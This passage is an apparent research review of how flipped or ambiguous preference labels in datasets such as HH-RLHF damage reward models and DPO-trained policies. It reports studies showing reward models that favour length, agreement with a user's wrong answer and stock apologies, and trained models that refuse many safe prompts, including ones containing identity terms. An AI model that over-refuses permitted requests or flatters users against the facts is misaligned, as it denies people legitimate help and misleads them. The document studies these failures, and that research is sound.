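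Some studies replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so replacing 50 per cent of the labels reverses only about 25 per cent of all labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score on the RewardBench benchmark of 0.843 with clean labels, 0.757 with half the labels random and 0.532 with all of them random. This result is consistent with the flipping experiments and does not show that reward models can tolerate 50 per cent flips.

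In a newer test on HH-RLHF, accuracy was a poor measure of the damage from flipped labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained 56 reward models on all 160,800 training pairs, using two language models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Its accuracy stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent flipped and fell to chance at 50 per cent.

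With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model ranked 11.3 per cent of the test pairs differently from its clean-label counterpart. Roughly 6.1 per cent of the pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. The flips need not have caused all of these changes, because two models trained on clean labels would also rank some pairs differently.

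Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly will score only 65 per cent, and a real loss of 10 points will appear as 5. And if about 27 per cent of the test pairs are harmlessness pairs, as in HH-RLHF as a whole, accuracy on those could fall by 10 points while overall accuracy fell by only 2.7.

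Wu found that the average score gap halved when 16 per cent of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. He attributes the difference to the larger model's capacity. But according to the formula, a model that fits the recorded preferences exactly must lose at least half of every gap by the time 25 per cent of the labels are flipped, so the larger model may have been more confident than its labels justified. The 33 per cent figure is also less certain, because it comes from a fitted curve and Wu tested no rate between 30 and 50 per cent.

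Annotators are unlikely to catch such flips. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers from HH-RLHF, then sometimes showed them the other answer as the one they had picked. In 91 per cent of 200 trials, they explained "their" choice without noticing the swap. He also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went undetected for months. Correcting it changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples.

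### Why a policy can get worse while accuracy holds

Developers ultimately care about the language model they train, called the policy. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter policy with DPO, on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They took the correct labels from a much larger reward model, so they knew the exact error rate. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the policy's answers beat the starting model's.

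Each additional 10 points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. At 45 per cent noise the policy still won more than half of the comparisons, and it did worse than the starting model only when the labels were completely random. *When Human Preferences Flip* quotes the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only above 40 per cent noise. The steep drop is expected from the formula, since the number of labels needed for a near-tie quadruples between 40 and 45 per cent.

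*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports losses of up to 73 per cent for some methods in control tasks where at most 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. These are the worst cases on particular datasets, and the paper proposes a competing method. The results may also have little bearing on language models.

A policy can get worse before the reward model's accuracy does, partly because reinforcement learning uses the size of the score gaps, while accuracy depends only on their direction. The training objective usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a safe and an unsafe answer start out equally likely and β is 1. With a gap of 2.20, the trained policy gives the safe answer 90 per cent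 of the time. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the gap is 0.66 and the policy gives the safe answer only 66 per cent of the time. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, but the second policy gives the unsafe answer more than three times as often.

The developer could lower β to 0.30, which would restore the 90 per cent. But no single value of β can correct every pair, because large gaps have shrunk more than small ones. For a pair with a clean gap of 4.60, the policy should give the unsafe answer 1 per cent of the time, but with 30 per cent of labels flipped and the lower β, it does so 6 per cent of the time. A lower β also gives more influence to any mistakes in the ranking.

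Shrinking gaps do no harm if the developer only picks the highest-scoring answer from a set. Sun and colleagues point out that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves this choice unchanged. Here the damage comes from ranking errors, and it can be larger than accuracy suggests. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

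while picking the best of many answers achieves a share ρ of the improvement that a perfect scorer would. Lowering ρ from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent but halves the improvement. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracy falls by only 5 points.

Wu tested this kind of selection on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers, each noisy reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the unflipped labels scored the selections. The selected answers improved less as more labels were flipped, and did not improve at all with 50 per cent flipped. Yet every noisy model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The model used for evaluation was also trained on HH-RLHF labels, so the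 test measures agreement with the original labels and cannot detect errors already in them.

DPO has no separate reward model to average out the flips before they reach the policy. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, compared it with an ordinary reward model under random flips. They used Llama 2 and about 12,000 training pairs from HH Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data:

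| Labels flipped | Share of correct labels | Separate reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 86.3% | 53.2% |

Kong and colleagues call both results reward accuracy. They describe the DPO figure as a win rate for the policy's own answers, but it probably measures how often the policy scores the chosen test answer above the rejected one. DPO's accuracy roughly follows the share of correct labels and falls below it at high flip rates. We would expect this if the policy ranked each new pair by the label of one similar training pair instead of averaging over many. The separate reward model kept 86 per cent accuracy on the same kind of data, so the labels still contained useful information after the flips.

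### When errors depend on the content

Under content-dependent noise, the factor 1 − 2e varies from pair to pair and can be negative for some subjects even if the average error rate is low. Suppose 2 per cent of the pairs are about mixing household chemicals, and ignorance or a misleading instruction makes 70 per cent of their labels wrong. The error rate is 5 per cent for all other pairs, so the average is 6.3 per cent. For a chemicals pair in which informed annotators would prefer the safe answer 95 per cent of the time, p′ is 0.32, and the reward model learns to score the unsafe answer 0.75 higher than the safe one.

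Overall accuracy on correct test labels would fall by at most 2 points, even if the model ranked every chemicals pair backwards. If the test labels came from the same annotators, the model would gain accuracy by learning their mistake.

*When Human Preferences Flip* tests noise of this kind. Its flipping rule calculates a flip probability from features of each pair, such as the length of the answers, and reverses every label for which the probability exceeds 0.8. Similar pairs therefore tend to be reversed together. HH Golden was one of the datasets, so the results can be set beside those of Kong and colleagues. The "corrected DPO" columns are for a variant of DPO, called rDPO, that adjusts its loss for a constant flip rate:

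| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, content-dependent flips | Corrected DPO, random flips | Corrected DPO, content-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 83.5% | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 73.3% | 93.9% | 73.7% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 58.6% | 90.5% | 56.8% |

Ordinary DPO does no worse with content-dependent flips than with random ones, but a loss that corrects for a constant flip rate does. The correction recovers most of the accuracy lost to random flips, because most labels among similar pairs are still correct. When flips depend on content, most labels are wrong for some kinds of pair, and at a 40 per cent flip rate the correction doesn't help at all. The random-flip results come from a larger language model and fewer training pairs, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a gap of 34 points is hard to explain by those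 differences alone.

The same experiments measured how often a language model judge preferred the policy's answers to those of the starting model. For ordinary DPO with Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Labels flipped | HH Golden, accuracy | HH Golden, win rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
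| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH Golden, flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduced accuracy by 5 points and the win rate by 53 points, leaving the policy worse than the model it started from. This is the most relevant result for safety, since HH Golden has about as many training pairs as harmless-base and is probably based on it. HH Golden's chosen and rejected answers come from different distributions, so a model may recognise most chosen answers by their style without learning to write good ones. DPO accuracy also depends only on how the probabilities of the two given answers change relative to each other. A policy can rank them correctly while making both less likely and writing something worse than either.

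UltraFeedback shows the opposite pattern. As accuracy fell almost to chance, the win rate dropped, recovered and ended only 3 points lower. Among larger policies, with 20 per cent of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral 7B ranked 71 per cent of pairs correctly but won only 46 per cent of its comparisons, while Llama 3.1 8B ranked 74 per cent correctly and won 63 per cent. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy, whether accuracy stays high or falls.

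Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random flips and two kinds of noise that were more common on close pairs. In both kinds, the better answer in every pair was still more likely to be preferred than rejected. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that content-dependent noise is worse when this condition fails, as it does under the rule in *When Human Preferences Flip* and in the example with household chemicals.

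Wu flipped 30 per cent of the labels, either at random or on targeted pairs. When he flipped the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its clean-label counterpart on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent for random flips and 23 per cent for the pairs with the largest gaps. He concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage. But he reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas annotators who guess on close pairs would get about half of them right. The result is also surprising, because a flipped label on a clear pair contradicts the model more strongly and should have a larger weight in training. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most of the learning signal, but this is true only while the labels on the clear pairs agree with the model.

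## Which surface features do models learn from ambiguous pairs?

Random flips weaken the link between the label and every property of the answers by the same factor, while ambiguous pairs weaken only the link between the label and safety. A surface feature such as length, tone or a stock refusal phrase can therefore predict the label better than safety does, even if no annotator made a mistake. Researchers have found that reward models rely on many such features, but showing that ambiguous labels caused this is much harder.

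### Why ambiguity favours surface features

Suppose a reward model follows a single rule, such as "prefer the safe answer" or "prefer the longer answer". Let the rule's lead be the percentage of pairs where it agrees with the label minus the percentage where it contradicts the label. In the HH-RLHF sample that Kumar and colleagues filtered, the two answers differ in safety in 9.8 per cent of pairs. "Prefer the safe answer" agrees with the label in 8.0 per cent of all pairs and contradicts it in 1.8 per cent, so its lead is 6.2 points. A model following this rule can only guess on the remaining pairs, so its accuracy is 53.1 per cent, like that of the perfect safety classifier in the third section.

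Now suppose that exactly one answer in every pair has some surface feature, and that annotators choose this answer 60 per cent of the time. A rule that prefers the feature has a lead of 20 points and an accuracy of 60 per cent. For comparison, the first two rows below describe an invented dataset in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, and the labels are right as often as they are in the 9.8 per cent:

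| Dataset | Lead of the safety rule | Lead of the surface rule |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair differs in safety | 63 | 20 |
| The same pairs, with 30% of labels flipped at random | 25 | 8 |
| Only 9.8% of pairs differ in safety | 6 | 20 |

The flips multiply both leads by 0.4, the factor 1 − 2e from the previous section, so safety remains about three times as predictive as the surface feature. The ambiguous pairs cut safety's lead to a third of its original size but don't change the surface feature's lead.

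The lead also determines how fast training picks up a rule. Let a rule's weight be the number of points it adds to the score gap when it applies. If all scores start equal, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight is half the lead, so the first update raises the surface rule's weight more than three times as much. Fitting each rule on its own, with a step size of 1, gives:

| Updates | Weight of the safety rule | Weight of the surface rule |
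|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 1.49 | 0.41 |

The safety rule ends up with a much larger weight than the surface feature because 82 per cent of the labels agree with it in the pairs where it applies. It also reduces the average loss slightly more, by 0.021 compared with 0.020 for the surface feature. The accuracies of 53 and 60 per cent therefore overstate the problem for a model that trains long enough on enough data. A model with both final weights would score a safe answer without the surface feature 1.09 above an unsafe answer with it. With the weights after ten updates, it would score the safe answer 0.10 below the unsafe one.

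Real answers also differ in many surface features at once. If four independent features each agree with the label 60 per cent of the time, their final weights add up to 1.62. An unsafe answer with all four would then outrank a safe answer with none, however long the training lasted.

When safety doesn't settle the choice, as with two safe answers about boiling an egg, annotators will usually choose the clearer or more detailed one. Any surface feature that goes with clarity or detail will then be more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. If annotators instead chose at random, the feature would be equally common in both on average, and the ambiguous pairs would only slow training down.

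The comparison also depends on the dataset. The 9.8 per cent comes from a sample that is probably mostly about helpfulness. For harmlessness pairs, the rough estimate in the second section was that 47 per cent of rejected answers and 24 per cent of chosen ones are unsafe. The safety rule's lead would then be 23 points, slightly more than the invented surface feature's.

### Which features predict the labels in HH-RLHF

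To find out which differences between answers go with annotators' choices, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that people can often tell what each one responds to. They applied it to the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text). For each dataset it found 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. Three of the features they report for HH-RLHF are:

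| Feature of the answer | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | 24% | +7 points |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | 23% | −14 points |
| Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | 9% | −14 points |

Only the last feature concerns harm. Annotators penalised it about as heavily as evasiveness, but the answers differ in evasiveness in two and a half times as many pairs. The invented example shows the same pattern, although the published features are a selection and the similarity of the two figures, 9 and 9.8 per cent, may be a coincidence.

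The second and third features can also have opposite effects on how a refusal is scored. Refusing to help with a burglary avoids the penalty for engaging with a crime, but a vague refusal may incur the penalty for deflecting. A reward model has to use the request to learn when evasiveness is acceptable. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve their predictions of the label. They suggest that the answers often reveal what the user asked, which is plausible, but the result also means that most of the signal their method can detect is available without reading the request.

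Across seven datasets, the features that Movva and colleagues identified predicted the labels better than guessing, with an average of 67 per cent of the improvement that a full reward model achieved. They warn that a feature that predicts choices may not have caused them, but add that models can still learn it.

Whether annotators favor or disfavor a surface feature varies between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points. Reddit users like jokes and informal language, while the HH-RLHF annotators disliked them. These preferences therefore depend on who the annotators were and which answers they saw, and a developer who merges several datasets also combines their preferences for surface features.

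*Dataset Featurization* (2025) applies a similar approach to HH-RLHF, using a linear model with 50 features to predict how good an answer is. The largest coefficients are for educational content (0.283), implying a misunderstanding (−0.215) and a structure with clear, distinct sections (0.206). These are sensible signs of a helpful answer, but they don't show whether it is safe, since instructions for making a weapon can be educational and well organised.

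### How training on HH-RLHF changed a reward model

A reward model does not necessarily reward the features that predict labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) examined two public reward models from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. Both have 435 million parameters and were trained on the same three datasets of summaries, answers to questions and synthetic instructions. One was also trained on HH-RLHF, so comparing the two gives an idea of what HH-RLHF added.

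GPT-4 Turbo marked every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Revel and colleagues regressed the scores on these features, with a separate constant for each pair to control for differences between prompts. With other features equal, the first model scored a harmless text 0.85 lower than a harmful one, while the model trained on HH-RLHF scored it 2.09 higher. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

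This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument about ambiguity. The preference for eloquence existed before either model could have learned it from HH-RLHF, and training on a dataset full of ambiguous pairs weakened it. The two coefficients resemble the final weights in the invented example, where the weight for safety is large and the weight for a surface feature is smaller. However, they measure how much the score changes when answers differ in a feature, not how many pairs are ranked differently because of it. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of harmlessness may also reflect tone or politeness, in which case part of the 2.09 is a reward for style.

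The model trained on HH-RLHF still ranked 26 per cent of the dataset's pairs against the human label, compared with 43 per cent for the first model. Both models disagreed with the human label on 18 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label on only 34 per cent of these, compared with 86 per cent of the pairs where both models agreed with it. Revel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to ambiguous entries. A careful reader might also dispute the labels on many of these pairs, so a reward model that doesn't reproduce them has not necessarily learned the wrong thing.

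Their test of tone is less reassuring. They had the texts rewritten and scored again, and entries that sounded more positive often moved the ranking further from the human preference. Unlike the regression, this test changes the text, so it comes closer to showing that tone affects the score.

### Length bias when the criterion is clear

Length is the best-studied surface feature, but the main experiments don't involve safety. For *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three sets of helpfulness pairs. In WebGPT, people chose the better answer, while in Stack, a set of technical questions, users' upvotes determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one from a prompt designed to get a good answer and the other from a prompt designed to get a bad one.

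| Dataset | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in these datasets, yet the reward models' scores depended heavily on length. For the last two columns, Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won as often as they lost, by the same margins of length. The correlation between length and score disappeared in two datasets, and accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance, so length may have been most of what that reward model had learned. In RLCD the correlation remained, perhaps because other features of the good answers were correlated with length.

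RLCD is the most informative of the three about ambiguity. Its prompts defined which answer was supposed to be better, so the criterion is known for every pair, yet the correlation with length is still 0.67. A length bias therefore does not require ambiguous criteria. Good answers are often longer, so even labels that follow their criterion perfectly will correlate with length.

The policies trained with these reward models learned to write longer answers, with the average growing from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2 per cent of the gain in score remained on WebGPT and 27 per cent on RLCD. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the original in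 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons and 64 per cent of RLCD comparisons, against 58 and 63 per cent for the policies trained with a real reward model. These judges may also be biased towards long answers.

Some newer reward models penalize length instead of rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, where lengthening an answer does not affect whether it is correct. It compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, and then with a version of the correct answer padded to 477 words. The oldest model, probably the OpenAssistant model trained on HH-RLHF that Revel and colleagues studied, performed at chance on answers of normal length but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference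 for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

All five models also penalised uncertainty. When the writer of a correct answer began by admitting they were not entirely sure, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent. A careful answer about taking another painkiller might score lower than a confident one for the same reason. The HH-RLHF labels contain a similar penalty, but the newer models, which were trained on other data, have it too.

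Agreement with the user was another weakness. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model preferred the wrong answer in 31 and 58 per cent of cases, so the later training must matter.

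Reward models get some of their preferences from pretraining rather than from preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model they were built on. Reward models built on Llama favoured words associated with "agency", while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with "communion". Cleaner labels might weaken such preferences.

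### What reward models memorise

Surface features do the most damage when a reward model scores answers it was not trained on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a model's ranking of a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They trained a reward model with about 1 billion parameters separately on each of 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the human's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. A score near zero means either that the models learned enough from other pairs to rank this one correctly, or that they failed to do so even after training on it.

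The analysis covered two datasets, PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and Community Alignment, with 137,000. Language models marked 84 features in each answer, and a small network then predicted the scores from the differences in these features between the two answers in each pair. The network explained between 33 and 63 per cent of the variation in the scores.

In PRISM, where the answers come from 21 language models, the two strongest predictors were which model wrote an answer and how strongly the user preferred it. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular language models. They ranked unseen pairs much less accurately when a less popular model had written the better answer, and they got such pairs right mainly by memorising them. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the answers, the reward models had instead picked up on a group of users recruited in a second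 wave.

Fein and colleagues found a weaker version of the same bias. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Their test used pairs from many sources, while the reward models in PRISM were tested on the same styles they had trained on.

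This shortcut should matter little in harmless-base, because a single model wrote almost all of the answers. It could become a problem if a developer combines harmless-base with newer data. If the safe answers tend to come from a newer model, a reward model could score well by recognising that model's style.

The findings on refusals matter more for safety. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models readily generalised to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with the request, but had to memorise pairs in which it refused. The models also ranked unseen pairs well when the better answer was longer, and memorised the exceptions, some of which had a one-word chosen answer. Refusals are often short, so pairs in which the chosen answer refuses are often exceptions to both patterns.

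Neither collection comes from red-teaming, and in most of the conversations a refusal is the worse answer. "Prefer compliance" is a good rule for that data, and models learn it from labels that are mostly correct. The rule fails when a developer applies the reward model to dangerous requests. Verhoeven and colleagues also point out that five held-out runs per pair leave a lot of random variation, and that their results are associations, not causal estimates.

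Truly contested pairs behaved differently. In PRISM, answers that took sides on political questions fell in the middle of the scale, whether or not the models had trained on them. The models hardly memorised these pairs and could not predict them from others. If ambiguity made models fall back on surface features, the effect should appear in pairs they had not trained on, but this study did not measure how ambiguous a pair is in terms of safety.

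### Refusal phrases and identity terms

The most direct experiments on HH-RLHF come from Chehbouni and colleagues, who trained language models on three versions of the data: the helpfulness pairs alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They chose three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because none had much safety training, so any refusals would come from the new data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO.

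Chehbouni and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each XSTest prompt and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The last column is the difference between the two refusal rates:

| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% | 27.50 |
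| GPT-2 | Identity terms removed | 23.18% | 49.18% | 26.00 |
| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% | 1.32 |
| Pythia | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% | 28.24 |
| Pythia | Identity terms removed | 17.17% | 39.34% | 22.17 |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.85 |
| OPT | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% | 36.59 |
| OPT | Identity terms removed | 21.41% | 59.30% | 37.89 |

The harmlessness pairs taught all three models to refuse, and to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. But the models still refused many safe prompts. GPT-2 refused a third of them, and the models refused between three and six safe prompts for every ten unsafe prompts they refused.

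Some of the answers counted as refusals were apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full data and in 0.1 per cent of those from GPT-2 trained only on helpfulness. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute these apologies to the many chosen answers in harmless-base in which the assistant failed, 44.5 per cent in their audit. Matching answers against a list of phrases does not separate these apologies from refusals, so the models may be worse at judging danger than the table implies.

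Models can also learn surface features from unambiguous pairs. Suppose the chosen answer apologises for not understanding and the rejected one explains how to steal a car. The label is correct, because only the chosen answer is safe, but the model can learn to reward apologies instead of penalising help with theft, since both fit the label. More pairs of this kind would not help. The developer would need pairs in which the better answer is not the one that apologises, such as a thoughtful refusal chosen over a confused apology, or a useful answer to a harmless question chosen over an unnecessary "sorry".

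To test whether identity terms triggered refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of 50 identity terms into the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, which gave 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92 per cent of the safe prompts with the term "African American" and 88 per cent of those with "Hispanic", but 20 per cent of those with "older" and 30 per cent of those with "young". These differences broadly match how the terms are split between the two collections. "Old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, unlike "Muslim" and "Jewish".

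Filtering the data lowered the refusal rate on safe prompts for almost every term, which supports the explanation. But the filtered dataset is also smaller, and the table shows its harmful effect on unsafe prompts. After filtering, GPT-2's refusal rate fell by about 11 percentage points on safe prompts and 12 on unsafe ones, so it refused less often overall but was no better at telling the two apart. Pythia became slightly worse at distinguishing them. Chehbouni and colleagues designed the filter as a test and do not recommend it as a fix.

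Unlike length or an apology, an identity term in the prompt cannot by itself raise the score of one answer over the other, because both answers in a pair share the prompt. But the model can learn to combine the term with a feature of the answer, as in "after this word, prefer an answer that declines". This is the misleading clue from the fourth section, and it comes more from the uneven split of prompts between two criteria than from the share of pairs in which both answers are equally safe.

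DPO may also have made the effects larger than they would be in a separate reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin et al. (2026) find that the kind of scoring DPO produces relies more on superficial token-level cues. The imitation stage would have taught the models to apologise even without comparisons. The refusal rates were measured after both stages, so they can't show how much of the change came from the preference labels.

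### Separating ambiguity from other causes

A dataset can contain many ambiguous pairs and still teach a model about harm. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activity into 16,384 features, and ranked these by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers:

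s = (h_chosen − h_rejected) / (h_chosen + h_rejected + C)

Here h is the feature's total activity over all chosen or all rejected answers. C is the sum of these two totals, averaged over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The ratings of the 100 features with the largest contrast were concentrated near 5, while those of 100 random features were spread much more evenly. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

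That feature has a score of 0.59, and a positive score means it was more active in the chosen answers. One would expect a feature for harmful content to be more active in the rejected answers. It may respond to refusals that name the harm, or to the many chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF that are unsafe. The ranking shows that the feature separates chosen from rejected answers, but not that the reward model treats it as a sign of danger.

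Even so, the models scored 92 and 95 per cent on the safety section of RewardBench. Kumar and colleagues report that about 82 per cent of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have two unsafe answers, but if annotators consistently chose the less harmful one, the labels still reflect a difference in harm. In HH-RLHF, most of the ambiguous pairs have two safe answers, so their labels must depend on something other than harm. The argument about surface features applies mainly to pairs with two safe answers, and counting both kinds together would overstate the risk for PKU-SafeRLHF.

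Shi and colleagues looked for safety features and discarded the rest, including any that separated chosen from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety, so their results don't show how much of the score those features account for.

None of these experiments varied the share of ambiguous pairs while keeping everything else the same. This would not be hard to do with a dataset that has a safety label for each answer. A researcher could train one series of reward models on a fixed set of safe-against-unsafe pairs plus a growing number of pairs with two safe answers, in which the longer answer is always chosen. A second series would use the same pairs, but with random labels on the added ones. The researcher would then test both series on pairs in which the safe answer is shorter. Both might learn about safety more slowly as the added pairs took up more of the training, but only the first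 should start to prefer the long, unsafe answers. If the two series made equally many mistakes, the surface features that reward models learn would need another explanation.

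## Can faulty labels be found and repaired after collection?

Developers who download a preference dataset can't ask its annotators what they meant, but they can look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data and reverse them, remove them or give them less weight. These methods help with randomly flipped labels if most labels on similar pairs are right. However, they can't make a choice between two safe answers informative about safety. In about 90 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues filtered, the answers are both safe or both unsafe.

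### How to find a suspect label

Zhu and colleagues compared each text's label in harmless-base with the labels of the texts that had the closest embeddings. Their cleaning raised the accuracy of all three of their models. If three warnings about bleach are labelled "harmless" and a fourth, almost identical one is labelled "harmful", the fourth label is suspect. The method assumes that similar texts belong to the same class and that most of their labels are right. Both assumptions usually hold when labels are flipped at random, but not when they come from splitting preference pairs, as the third section explained.

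Wang and colleagues used reward models instead of neighbours. They trained ten models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different random order, and had each model score both answers in every pair. Preference strength is their term for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25 per cent of the pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. For a request to plan a running routine, where both answers only asked what the user wanted, preference strength was 0.003. For a request for the singer Demi Lovato's home address, the refusal scored 9.16 above an answer that gave one. This method assumes that a wrong label contradicts what the models learned from other pairs. If annotators repeat the same mistake on many similar pairs, the models learn it and the wrong labels get a high preference strength.

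In a third approach, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model ranks the pairs by the probability it gives to the label and keeps the top share, which is 1 minus the estimated noise rate. Each model then trains on the pairs the other kept, because a model that selected its own data could reinforce an early mistake by discarding the pairs that would correct it. Training also moves from pairs with large score gaps to pairs with small ones, so that neither model falls far behind the other.

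Exchanging data helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same dataset probably share many systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, so the exchange mainly protects against errors caused by randomness in training.

None of these methods works when most labels on a subject are wrong. In the fifth section's example, 70 per cent of the labels on mixing household chemicals were wrong, so the correct labels are the ones that don't fit the pattern. A developer who reversed every suspect label could make every label on the subject wrong.

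### What the voting study tested

Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by preference strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. Models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Models trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining groups did better. When the team reversed the labels in the two weakest groups and trained again, accuracy rose.

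This improvement follows almost automatically from the poor result before it. Reversing every label in a group should make the new model learn roughly the opposite scores, so an accuracy of 40 per cent before the reversal should become about 60 per cent afterwards. The experiment confirms that the labels in these groups tend to contradict the validation labels, but it doesn't show how much reversing them helps in a complete dataset.

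The validation labels for this analysis came from GPT-4, which relabelled pairs held back from HH-RLHF. The team sorted these pairs by preference strength too, in groups of 500:

| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the original label |
|---|---|
| Strongest 500 | 95.6% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Weakest 500 | 16.4% |

Reversing the weakest 500 labels would raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6 per cent, but reversing those with an average gap near zero would lower it to 45.6 per cent. A negative average gap therefore justifies reversing a label only if the gap is large.

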